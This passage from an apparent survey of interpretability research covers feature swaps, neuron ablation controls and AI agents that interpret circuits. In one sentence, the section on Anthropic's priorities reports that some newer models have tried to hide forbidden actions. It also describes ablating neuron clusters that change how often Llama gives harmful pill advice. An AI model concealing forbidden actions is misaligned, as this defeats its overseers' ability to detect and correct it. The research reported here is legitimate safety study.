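The more important test swapped one state for another. Birardi and Paulo suppressed the features for one question's city, state or capital and amplified those for another's, in any combination, while letting attention respond normally. They counted a swap as successful if the model then gave the other state's capital. As a control, they used the same number of random features from the same layers. They also repeated the test on three other kinds of question.

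| Questions | Pairs | Labelled features | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals of US states | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Authors of books, given a character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founders of companies, given a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| Painters, given a painting | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

On the state capitals, features chosen only for their influence in the graph, to the same total, succeeded 4.2 per cent of the time. The labels must therefore contain information that influence alone doesn't. When the target was Texas, for which a human annotation existed, the automated supernodes redirected 40 of the other 49 states to Austin, and the human ones redirected 38. The two did about equally well, but only half of each human swap came from the human annotation, because the automated method always chose the features to suppress.

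These success rates are also the best of several attempts. For each pair, Birardi and Paulo tried all seven combinations of city, state and capital and, where these failed, searched for a strength that worked. They did the same for the random controls, so the comparison is fair, but some successful combinations include features for the answer itself. Swapping only the state is a better test of two-step reasoning, because amplifying a group called "Say (Austin)" should produce "Austin" whether or not the model uses a representation of Texas.

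### Predicting activity and predicting effects

We can use a label such as "Texas" to predict that a group of features will be active when a text concerns Texas. We can also use it to predict that replacing the group with one for California will change the answer to "Sacramento". As with probes, the first prediction can be right and the second wrong. Birardi and Paulo cite Heap and colleagues (2025), who showed that automated scores for feature descriptions can be similar for trained models and for models with random weights, so a description can predict activity well even in a model that has learned nothing.

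ADAG's output contributions are closer to predictions of effects, but they are still estimates from gradients, made with attention frozen. Arora and colleagues' last experiment shows how far such estimates can be from an intervention's actual effect. They studied a prompt that sometimes leads Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to give dangerous advice about taking pills. They traced circuits for about 150 variants of the prompt, sorted the neurons into 20 clusters and measured how often the answers were harmful after they removed a cluster or doubled its activations. Without intervention, 28 per cent of the answers were harmful.

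| Label | Harmful answers, cluster removed | Harmful answers, cluster doubled |
|---|---|---|
| pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |
| urgent medication reminders | 0% | 52% |
| medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% |

The cluster "pills safety redirect" fits its label, since removing it makes harmful answers much more common. The next one responds to the word "ridiculous" in the prompt, but in this experiment it also has a large effect on safety, which its label doesn't cover. "Medication safety deflection" sounds like a safeguard, but removing it eliminated the harmful answers. Removing "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled them. Arora and colleagues think that "urgent medication reminders" may instead be involved in following instructions generally.

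These mismatches probably arose because ADAG built the labels from each cluster's effect on the first word of the answer, while the test judged the whole answer. A cluster may make a cautious opening more likely and still help the model give the advice that follows. A fall from 28 per cent to 0 is too large to be explained by the small sample of 50 answers behind each figure.

The type of intervention matters too. Birardi and Paulo found that in three of their four sets of questions, random features suppressed the original answer more than the labelled ones, though they hardly ever produced the intended new answer. Making "Austin" less likely is therefore weak evidence for the label "Texas", since many kinds of damage would have the same effect. Arora and colleagues' ablations are somewhat better evidence, because most of their other clusters had little effect. A swap, like the interchange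 interventions on the boxes, is a stricter test.

Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether changing it will steer the model's behaviour, which could help researchers choose which features to test. The result also suggests that annotators should look at what a feature feeds into as well as the texts that activate it. Researchers have also begun to give this work to AI agents that run their own experiments.

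### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic has moved away from the programme that produced attribution graphs. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the company's interpretability team used to concentrate on the long-term goal of fully understanding models by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the past year, it has prioritised research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and describing models at other levels of detail. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

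Lindsey's reasons have more to do with urgency than with any failure of circuit tracing. Newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their output may reveal less about what they are doing. Some have also tried to hide forbidden actions, and Anthropic wants to find out why. Lindsey says such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which parts of the context drove its decision. Those are questions about causes, and the pill experiment shows that a plausible label can lead researchers to the wrong answer.

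## Scar or Simba: what removing a group of neurons shows

In 2026 Goodfire published an experiment much like the removal of the "Dallas Texas" cluster. It gave Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, a two-step riddle about the Pride Lands, the setting of *The Lion King*. The model answered "Scar", the lion who kills the father of Simba, the main character. Goodfire then used an attribution graph to pick out a group of 18 neurons, which it labelled "Lion King", and removed them. The model now answered "Simba", and the probability of "Scar" was 0.24. When Goodfire instead removed 18 random neurons from the same layers, the probability of "Scar" was 0.91.

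The comparison with random neurons shows that this group matters for the answer. The label is less certain. Simba is also a character in *The Lion King*, so the model must have kept some information about the film without these neurons. Yavuz (2026) points out in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* that Goodfire did not report how it chose the size of the group, how it removed the neurons or what removing smaller groups would do.

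### Goodfire's case for single neurons

The riddle illustrates Cammarata's broader argument that researchers can study a model's neurons directly. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and Cammarata calls each direction a pole. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90 per cent of poles had one main job and about 7 per cent had two related ones. Some jobs that seem unrelated are extensions of an earlier one. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself". Cammarata considers the percentages rough because they depend on how much weak activity one includes and what counts as one job.

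Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied this more systematically in another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later ones use its output, then grouped the results into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. The researchers scored written descriptions of the neurons in three ways:

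- Detection: a language model used the description to judge whether the neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95 per cent of the time when the other passages were random text.
- Simulation: a language model predicted the neuron's activation at each token. For strong activations, these predictions made up for 73 per cent of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron.
- Writing: a language model used the description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

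Random text makes detection fairly easy, since a vague description may be enough to tell a passage about Colorado from one about cooking. Simulation is stricter because inaccurate values would harm the model's predictions. But all three scores measure how well a description predicts when the neuron is active, and such a description can leave out what the neuron does. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes "John" in two unrelated contexts, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the authorship of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John.

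Even accurate descriptions of single neurons would leave a lot to explain. Tigges and colleagues could zero the weakest 92.2 per cent of the activations they studied while raising the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on loss to 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. A group of 18 neurons can therefore determine an answer and still be a very small part of the computation behind it.

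### Twelve neurons that matter for every capital

Yavuz wanted to know how much of such a group is necessary. A group of 12 neurons has 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, few enough to test all of them.

The first study used Qwen3-0.6B and ten questions about capitals, each with two options, such as "A. Paris / B. Stockholm". The margin is the logit difference between the correct letter and the other one. Yavuz chose the six neurons that reduced the margin most when set to zero, plus the six with the next largest estimated effects, and then replaced the values of all 12 in several ways:

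| Replacement values | Typical fall in the margin |
|---|---|
| Zero | 27% |
| Average over other capital questions | 0% |
| Values from a question with the same correct letter | 0% |
| Values from a question with the other correct letter | −1% |
| Zero, for 12 random neurons | 0% |

Giving the neurons in this group their values from a question about a different capital did not change the answer. A researcher who had used only zero ablation would still have had good reason to trust the group. Zeroing it had far more effect than zeroing random neurons, and the effects of its members added up almost perfectly. The effect also held on rephrased questions, and zeroing the group reduced the margin by 24 per cent on ten new ones.

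This is because the neurons' activations hardly change from one question to the next, and only zero ablation removes the constant part. In Yavuz's group, the median activation size was 2.53, and the median deviation from a neuron's average was 0.12. Setting a typical neuron to zero therefore changes it about 21 times as much as setting it to its average. If the margin fell in proportion, removing the deviations would lower it by only about 1 per cent.

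The later layers seem to rely on this nearly constant signal, but it can't indicate whether the answer is Paris or Stockholm. The neurons might still help the model recognize a question with two lettered options, since all the prompts had that format. To test this, a researcher would have to vary the format.

### Which value to put in a component's place

Zero ablation can also make a circuit look better than it is. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), circuits preserved the model's prediction in 33 per cent of cases when the rest of the model was set to zero, but in only 3 per cent when the rest took values from another input. Setting the rest to zero also removes the components that oppose the answer.

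The choice of replacement value doesn't always change the conclusion. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ablating neurons selected for one domain hurt performance in that domain more than in others. In Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, this was true whether the replacement was zero, an average or a value from a contrasting prompt.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose choosing the constant that harms the model's predictions least. They argue that a replacement can damage a prediction in two ways. It deletes information about the input, and it may insert false information, which they call spoofing. Suppose a head carries the name "Mary" and a researcher replaces its output with one that carries "Alice". The replacement removes "Mary", but it also makes the model more likely to answer "Alice". To measure the head's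 importance, the researcher wants only the effect of removing "Mary".

Optimal ablation therefore replaces a component's output with

a* = the constant a that minimizes the average of L(M(x, a), M(x))

Here M(x) is the model's normal prediction on input x, M(x, a) is its prediction with the component set to a, and L measures the difference between them. Li and Janson search for the best constant a by starting from the component's average and adjusting it by gradient descent. They prove that no replacement chosen independently of the input can do less damage on average than the best constant, because a random replacement is a mixture of constants, and a mixture's average damage can't be lower than that of the best constant in it. Since every such replacement deletes all the component's information about the input, any damage beyond the best constant's must come from spoofing.

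On the names task in GPT-2 Small, optimal ablation of the median component did 11.1 per cent as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7 per cent as much as resampling and 33.0 per cent as much as mean ablation. If Li and Janson are right about the cause, most of the measured effect of a typical ablation on this task comes from inserting misleading values.

Optimal ablation would presumably rate Yavuz's 12 neurons as unimportant too, because replacing their activations with the best constant can't do more damage than replacing them with their average. But this method only measures how much worse the model performs without a component's information, and doesn't show what that information is about.

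### Patching in the intermediate answer

In the second study, Yavuz used questions whose intermediate answer is a recognizable word, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The model has to get from the film to Simba and from Simba to Scar. Yavuz wrote 20 such questions and, for each of three models, kept the 10 or 11 that the model answered correctly by a sufficient margin.

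For each chain, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their values at the last token with the values they had when the model was given only the first step ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). The margin is now the logit of "Scar" minus the logit of "Simba", so if it falls by more than 100 per cent, "Simba" has the higher logit.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
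| Chains where the preference moved to the intermediate answer | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| The same with 12 random neurons | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Typical fall in the margin | 152% | 189% | 182% |
| Fall with values from a different chain's two-step question | 85% | 92% | 85% |
| Fall when the same neurons are patched on other chains | 18% | 9% | 11% |

The models' written answers began with the intermediate answer in 9, 9 and 8 chains respectively. Unlike the neurons in the capitals study, these are sensitive to values from other questions. However, values from an unrelated chain caused a fall roughly half as large as the matching values did. Part of the effect therefore comes from disrupting the original answer, and Yavuz doesn't claim that the neurons represent only the intermediate answer.

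The separate logits are better evidence of what the patch contains. Patching typically raised the logit of the intermediate answer by 4.1 and lowered that of the right answer by 3.7. Zeroing a separately chosen group of neurons had a more one-sided effect, especially in Qwen3-1.7B, where the logit of the intermediate answer typically rose by only 0.5. Even so, zeroing made that model answer "Simba" to the Lion King question. The unmodified models also tended to give the intermediate answer when they got a chain wrong. Producing "Simba" may therefore require little more than interrupting the second step, which is another reason to be careful with the label in Goodfire's experiment.

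The neurons chosen for one chain had little effect on others (last row of the table), even when Yavuz patched in values from the other chain's own first step. They therefore don't seem to be a general store for intermediate answers. When their own chain was rephrased, nearly the same subsets had the largest effects (rank correlation 0.97 or 0.98). Whether transfer supports a label depends on the role the label describes. In the capitals study, transfer to new questions was a sign that the neurons carried nothing specific to each question.

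### How few neurons are enough

Removing the full group was rarely necessary to change the answer. On the Lion King question, removing 4 neurons was enough to change Qwen3-1.7B's preference, while the minimum was 7 in Gemma-3-1B and 8 in Llama-3.2-1B. Across all the chains, the smallest sufficient subset ranged from 1 to 8 neurons. Two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer in 3 of the 10 chains where removing the full group had changed it in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B.

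These counts depend partly on the margin by which the model favoured the right answer at the start. Suppose that patching any one of six neurons lowers the margin by 1, and that these effects add up. If the margin is 2.5, any three neurons are enough to change the answer, so the group contains two separate sufficient sets. If the margin is 4.5, it takes five, and any two sets of five must share at least four neurons, even though each neuron has the same effect as before. Yavuz's results fit this pattern. Separate sufficient sets appeared in 13 of the 15 chains with a margin below 4 logits and in 4 of the 13 with a higher margin. Yavuz chose that cut-off after seeing some of the data and calls the finding exploratory.

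A small subset that changes an answer is also different from a small subset that can preserve it. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, tested the second kind at Goodfire. They searched Llama-3.1-8B for groups of neurons that influence the same predictions across millions of prompts. One group of six promotes words that begin with a vowel after "an". The researchers switched off nearly all the other neurons in the same six layers and tried all 64 subsets of the group, measuring the KL divergence from the normal prediction:

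| Neurons kept | Average divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Only the strongest | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

The group is necessary, but no single neuron in it is, even the one that contributes most on its own. Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting. Some groups don't have this redundancy. In a group that copies words from the context, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

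Yavuz's results don't refute Goodfire's finding about its 18 neurons, because Yavuz tested different neurons in smaller models, with at most 1.7 billion parameters compared with Goodfire's 32 billion. Yavuz also chose candidates mainly by their individual effects, which may miss neurons that matter only in combination, and compared each group with just one random group.

### Controls for a label about content

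Yavuz recommends reporting the original margin and the sizes of the subsets that are enough to change the answer, and adding a matched-content control that replaces the neurons' values with their values from other questions. For the "Lion King" group, these could come from a similar riddle about another film. If the model still answered "Scar", the neurons would probably not identify the film. If it named a character from the other film, the label would have much stronger support, as the "Texas" label did after the California swap.

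Random neurons may also be too weak a comparison if they are less active than the chosen ones, because setting them to zero then changes less. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), a study of an image model, instead measures the effect of equally large changes at the same place. Another useful comparison is a group selected for a different task. Li and Subramani used this comparison to show that many circuits of heads and MLPs weren't specific to the task they were selected for.

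To avoid one source of confusion, Shilov and colleagues set aside 17 "always on" neurons, which were among the most influential on more than 20 per cent of prompts. They left these neurons active when testing whether a group was sufficient. Of the prompts on which the full "an" group passed their tests, 99.7 per cent ended in "an", which supports labelling the group as being about that word.

But their tests all use zero ablation, which is less suitable for testing labels about content that varies between prompts. One group of seven neurons helps the model repeat the name of a file, "Delta.exe", from earlier in the text. Removing them changes the prediction from "Delta" to "location", so they matter for copying the name. To show that they carry the name itself, a researcher would have to insert their values from a prompt about another file and see whether the model then predicts the other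 file's name.

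## AI agents as interpreters of circuits

Swapping one file's name for another is a simple experiment, but somebody has to think of it, write the prompts, run the patch and interpret the result, then repeat the process for the next component. In 2026 two groups of researchers gave this work to AI agents, which are language models that choose and run their own experiments. Both systems receive an already discovered circuit and must explain what its parts do. The main difference is how the researchers checked the explanations. Haklay and colleagues compared them with labels that human researchers had published, in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (March 2026). Khan, Kohli and colleagues used networks trained to follow known programs, so each part's true role is known, in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026).

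### An agent that tests its own guesses

Haklay and colleagues built their agent on Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model from Anthropic. It has four tools. It can read attention patterns, project a component's output onto the vocabulary, patch a component's output from one prompt into another, and list the positions of the tokens in a prompt. It starts with 20 prompts and a few ready-made results, and studies one component at a time:

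1. Analyse the latest results.
2. Write down three to five hypotheses that could explain them.
3. Propose experiments to decide between the hypotheses, using the original prompts or new ones.
4. Repeat until one hypothesis seems well supported, then write a short description of the component.

On average this took 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component. Claude then grouped components with similar descriptions, without running any more experiments.

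In one run the agent studied head 9.9, a Name Mover in the names task. It noticed that the head attended mostly to the person who wasn't giving anything, and suggested five explanations. To choose between them, it wrote sentences with other verbs ("Sarah talked to"), with the names in a different order, and with three people. It concluded that the head finds the human recipient of an action and doesn't respond to companies.

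This is close to the published label. But the agent also concluded that the head carries structural information rather than the identity of a name, because patching it did not transfer particular names. That conclusion is probably wrong, since the agent's own projections showed the head strongly promoting the name it attended to. Patching one head can also leave the answer unchanged because the other Name Movers still support the original name.

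### Six circuits and an answer key

Haklay and colleagues tested the agent on six published circuits, two of which perform tasks not yet described in this report. In one, the model completes an acronym, for example by giving the last letter of "CEO" after "The Chief Executive Officer". In the other, it reads a list of coloured objects and gives the colour of one of them.

| Task | Model | Published groups | Components |
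|---|---|---|---|
| Names | GPT-2 Small | 6 | 18 heads |
| Names | Pythia-160M | 7 | 14 heads |
| Acronyms | GPT-2 Small | 3 | 8 heads |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 Small | 2 | 4 MLPs and 8 heads |
| Boxes | LLaMA-7B | 4 | 64 heads |
| Coloured objects | GPT-2 Medium | 3 | 27 heads |

Another language model, GPT-5, read each of the agent's descriptions and picked the published description that fitted it best. The agent scored a point if the published description was for the group the component belonged to. For comparison, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.1 a fixed set of results from the same tools and asked for a description in a single pass. Both systems did fairly well, but neither consistently matched the human researchers. The agent did no better overall than the single-pass system.

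Part of the reason may be that the test is lenient, since it only requires picking the best of two to seven descriptions. In the greater-than circuit, one published group contains all the heads and the other all the MLPs, so knowing the type of component would probably be enough to choose correctly. The agent also gets no credit for what it learned from its new sentences, because the published labels don't cover them. Haklay and colleagues still consider the agent's ability to test and revise hypotheses an important advantage.

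The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that activation oracles also gave interpretability agents no clear gains. Activation oracles are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

### Doubtful labels and memorized ones

Sometimes the agent's interpretation differed from the published label, and the label was inaccurate. Earlier researchers had called head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but the agent did not consistently find that pattern. When Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 passages of ordinary text, it attended most to the previous token in only 42 per cent of cases.

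The researchers, four of whom had worked on the original box study, also examined the 40 Value Fetchers in the box task, heads that supposedly find the right object and copy it to the last word. On 500 examples, only 12 of the 40 heads attended most to the right object more than half the time. Head 15.5 did so in 90 per cent of cases, but head 14.13 in only 2 per cent. The output of head 24.5 promoted one of the wrong objects above every other word in 66 per cent of cases.

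These results don't refute the label for the group, because the original test patched all 40 heads together. A head that promotes a wrong object may also be fetching a value from the wrong place, especially as LLaMA-7B often gets these questions wrong. But "fetches the right object" doesn't accurately describe many of the individual heads.

The AI model may also have memorized the published answers. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.1 about the names circuit without letting it run experiments, it correctly listed all the Name Movers and S-Inhibition heads. GPT-5, the judge, had also memorized parts of the circuit. The memorization was easy to miss because Claude's analysis never mentioned recognizing the task, rarely used the published terms, and gave imperfect explanations. For the box task, Claude answered that it did not know of a published circuit, but it still guessed an algorithm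 broadly like the published one.

### Scrambling the evidence

To find out whether Claude was using the experiments or its memory, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the results in the names task. They shuffled the numbers in each result and mixed them with the originals:

result shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

For both the agent and the single pass, accuracy hardly changed at low values of α but fell substantially above 0.7. Memory alone therefore can't explain their accuracy on clean results.

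Claude may have performed well at lower values of α because it relied on memory, or because it recognized the real pattern despite the noise. Suppose a head gives 80 per cent of its attention to the recipient in every sentence. With α at 0.6, the recipient still receives at least 32 per cent each time. The shuffled results add a false peak of 48 per cent, but if the shuffling differs between sentences, that peak appears in different places. Ten sentences would probably be enough to see which pattern is real.

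The fall at higher values doesn't rule out some help from memory either. Shuffled results contradict what Claude remembers, which is different from giving it no results. Claude could use its memory to interpret ordinary results and stop relying on that memory when the evidence clearly disagrees.

### Swapping two heads' weights

Haklay and colleagues also propose a measure that needs no published labels. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should make little difference to the model. The researchers exchange the weights that determine where the heads attend (W_Q and W_K), and separately those that determine what they write (W_V and W_O). The distance between the heads is

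distance = ½ × (change after swapping W_Q and W_K + change after swapping W_V and W_O)

The change is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the model's predictions before and after the swap, which is 0 when they are identical. The researchers average it over 40 examples and score each grouping by its silhouette, as Arora and colleagues did for clusters of neurons. For one head this is

silhouette = (b − a) / the larger of a and b

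where a is its average distance to the rest of its own group and b its average distance to the nearest other group. If a is 0.1 and b is 0.2, the head scores 0.5. A negative score means that the head is closer to another group than to its own.

| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, average | Single pass, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
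| Names, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The published groups score well above random ones, which gives them some independent support. On most tasks, both automated systems score between the two, and their results vary widely from run to run. In four of the five tasks, groupings with higher scores tend to agree better with the published groups, but in Pythia-160M there is almost no relationship (a rank correlation of 0.03).

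The measure tests only which heads belong together, so the description of a good group could still be completely wrong. It may also treat two unimportant heads as interchangeable, because swapping them would change little whatever they do. Haklay and colleagues call the measure a proof of concept.

### Training a network to follow a program

Khan and colleagues avoided published labels by using networks whose workings are known in advance. The method starts with a compiler described by Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*. It converts a short program into the weights of a transformer. One such program is the one that Miller and colleagues used to compare ablations, which gives the share of x's so far. It has two steps:

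is_x = 1 if the token is "x", otherwise 0

fraction = the average of is_x over all positions so far

Steps that handle each position separately become MLPs, and steps that combine positions become attention heads. Each variable gets directions in the residual stream that no other variable uses. For the input "x a c x", the MLP writes 1, 0, 0, 1 and the attention head writes 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

Compiled networks look very unlike trained ones, because most of their weights are zero. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore train a new transformer to follow the compiled one. They assign each step of the program to a component and train the transformer with three goals:

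- It gives the right answer on ordinary inputs.
- If a component with an assigned step receives its value from another input, the answer changes just as it would in the program.
- If a component without an assigned step receives its value from another input, the answer stays the same.

Without the third goal, a component outside the intended circuit could perform part of the computation. Training continues until the transformer passes both kinds of swap test on every validation example. The resulting weights are distributed much like those of an ordinarily trained network.

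The answer key is still open to question. Gupta and colleagues found that setting some components outside the circuits to zero changed the model's answer. They say this may mean that the circuits are not entirely correct, though it may also reflect the known problems with zero ablation.

### 84 circuits and five role tags

Khan and colleagues turned 84 of these networks into a benchmark called AgenticInterpBench. They left out the names task because AI models may have memorized it. The circuits have 163 components, 120 MLPs and 43 attention heads. The researchers traced each one back to its step in the program, wrote a short description of its role and gave it one of five tags:

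| Tag | What the component does | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Mapper | Transforms the value at each position separately | 72 |
| Combiner | Merges two or more signals | 33 |
| Aggregator | Summarizes several positions, for instance as a count | 32 |
| Indicator | Detects a property of a single token | 15 |
| Router | Moves content from one position to another | 11 |

Their agent, HyVE, first observes a component by planning some measurements, writing code to take them and summarizing the results. It then proposes a hypothesis without having seen the five tags. To test the hypothesis, it must design an intervention, predict the result, run the experiment and decide whether the hypothesis survives. If the hypothesis fails, it proposes another, up to three in total. If none survives, it keeps the last one as a tentative explanation. After studying all the components, it assigns the tags, writes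 the final descriptions and states what task the circuit performs.

The researchers ran HyVE with four language models:

| Model | Role tags | Written descriptions | Task | Code that ran without errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 58% | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 59% | 83% | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 46% | 63% | 52% |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 25% | 25% | 62% |

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the descriptions and the task statements, and the researchers used the lower of the two grades. A partly correct description received half marks. The grades agreed well with those of two human raters.

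The scores make tagging look harder than it is. In this benchmark, every aggregator or router is an attention head, and every component with another tag is an MLP. Calling every head an aggregator and every MLP a mapper would give the right tag for 104 of the 163 components (64 per cent) without any experiments.

The task scores are also weak evidence that HyVE understood the circuits, because it sees examples of each task's inputs and outputs and is instructed to trust them if they conflict with its findings. The written descriptions are a better test because they must explain what a component does in its particular circuit. None of the models reached 60 per cent on them.

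### One circuit worked through

In the network trained to compute the share of x's, the MLP in layer 0 computes is_x and head 1.2 averages it. HyVE, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, first compared the MLP's outputs for different letters. The outputs for "x" differed from the rest by about 2.65, while those for the other letters differed from each other by at most 0.07. HyVE proposed that the MLP detects "x". It then replaced the MLP's output at an "x" with the MLP's output at another letter, which had about 97 per cent of the predicted effect. The reverse patch had about 99 per cent. HyVE tagged the MLP as an indicator, and both the tag and the description were correct.

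Its description of head 1.2 was only partly correct. It correctly wrote that the head reads is_x from earlier positions and computes a running share, but it also wrote that the head attends preferentially to the x's. The head actually attends equally to every position so far. At the last position of "x a c x", the right answer is 1/2, and the table shows what different attention patterns would produce.

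| Pattern | Attention to x, a, c, x | Average of is_x |
|---|---|---|
| Equal attention | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Twice as much to each x | 1/3, 1/6, 1/6, 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Only the x's | 1/2, 0, 0, 1/2 | 1 |

In its test, HyVE replaced the head's output with its average and checked whether the effect varied with the share of x's. This can show that the head is needed to compute the share, but not how it distributes its attention, so validation did not catch the mistake.

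### Why validation fails

Khan and colleagues had people examine the process for 17 components. With GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini, HyVE's observations fully supported 16 of its 17 hypotheses. The plans for testing them were less reliable. On a scale from 0 (doesn't test the hypothesis) to 2 (tests it fully), GPT-5.4 averaged 1.71, Gemini 1.41, Claude 1.24 and Qwen 0.71. The raters agreed only moderately on these scores, so the smaller differences between models may not be meaningful.

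GPT-5.4 planned the best tests, but nearly half of its code failed. Common errors included using arrays of the wrong shape and not accounting for the marker at the start of a text, which shifts every position by one. Claude's code nearly always ran but often did not fully test the hypothesis.

Skipping validation altogether lowered the scores for written descriptions by only 1 to 7 percentage points, depending on the model. Many first guesses were evidently good enough to earn the same score without a test. This may also help explain why Haklay and colleagues' agent did no better than a single pass. Khan and colleagues argue that even a correct guess shouldn't count as an explanation of the mechanism until an intervention has supported it.

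An agent without a prescribed procedure may not run such tests. The researchers gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, using the same Claude model. It intervened on the network in only 15 of them, and in 4 of the others it inferred the task from the examples without loading the network. It still identified the task as often as HyVE did.

### Adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B

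Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on an ordinary language model, Llama-3-8B, using a published circuit for sums of the form A + B + C. They selected ten components and established their roles with their own experiments. Five are attention heads that carry the numbers to the last position. The other five are later components. Four of these seem to promote the answer but make almost no difference when removed. For example, the output of the layer 31 MLP, when projected onto the vocabulary, has the right answer among the top five candidates 57 per cent of the time, but removing this MLP lowers accuracy only from 100 to 99 per cent.

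| | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Validation worked well for head 16.1. Claude first proposed that this head was the main carrier of C, but removing it had no effect. Claude then proposed that the head was a backup, a role that ablating one head at a time would not have revealed. Removing the head together with two others that carry C lowered accuracy significantly more than removing those two alone, as the new hypothesis predicted. In the researchers' own experiments, accuracy was 41 per cent without the two other heads and 12 per cent without all three.

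Gemini often treated a component's projected output as proof that the component caused the answer. Its written descriptions scored highest on the benchmark, by one point, but by far the lowest on these ten components. This sample is too small to rank the models, but the reversal is a reason not to choose an agent for real circuits by its benchmark score.

### What circuits with known answers can show

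A circuit whose workings are already known is most useful for showing that a method fails. If HyVE wrongly describes a head in a network with two working parts, disagreement between experts about what the head does can't explain the error. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, used the same kind of network to find a fault in faithfulness scores. On one task, they compared the known circuit with altered circuits of the same size. When everything outside the circuit was set to zero, the worse circuit got the higher faithfulness score in 71.7 per cent of the comparisons. In those cases, it matched the full model's answers on new prompts 61 percentage points less often than the other circuit, on average.

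An agent's success on AgenticInterpBench is harder to interpret. Lindner and colleagues describe tests on compiled networks as a minimum bar, not a full validation. The benchmark's networks each follow one algorithm and have about two relevant components on average. Training pushes each component towards a single role and keeps the rest of the network from affecting the answer. In ordinary models, a head may have several roles, and other heads may compensate when researchers remove it. The benchmark's algorithms also produce definite outputs, whereas many heads in language models only make some words more or less likely.

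A method may fail on InterpBench because of how the benchmark's networks were trained. Edge attribution patching, which relies on gradients, did poorly there, and Gupta and colleagues suspect that this is partly because their training method leaves very small gradients.

The results are also specific to the AI models tested, and newer ones are now available. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten more recent agents, including Kimi K3, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on a related task. Each agent had to search 131,072 features in one layer of Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT for the one that best represents a concept, such as the Portuguese language. The best agent scored 92.91 for choosing features that respond only to the concept, close to the 98.92 for features chosen by experts. When the researchers used the features to steer the model's writing towards the concept, the best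 agent's features scored 31.47 and the experts' features scored 57.75.

The agents could measure only when features were active and could not try steering before they submitted an answer, so the gap doesn't show that they are bad at testing causes. But Tan and colleagues also found that the agents often misread the measurements they had.
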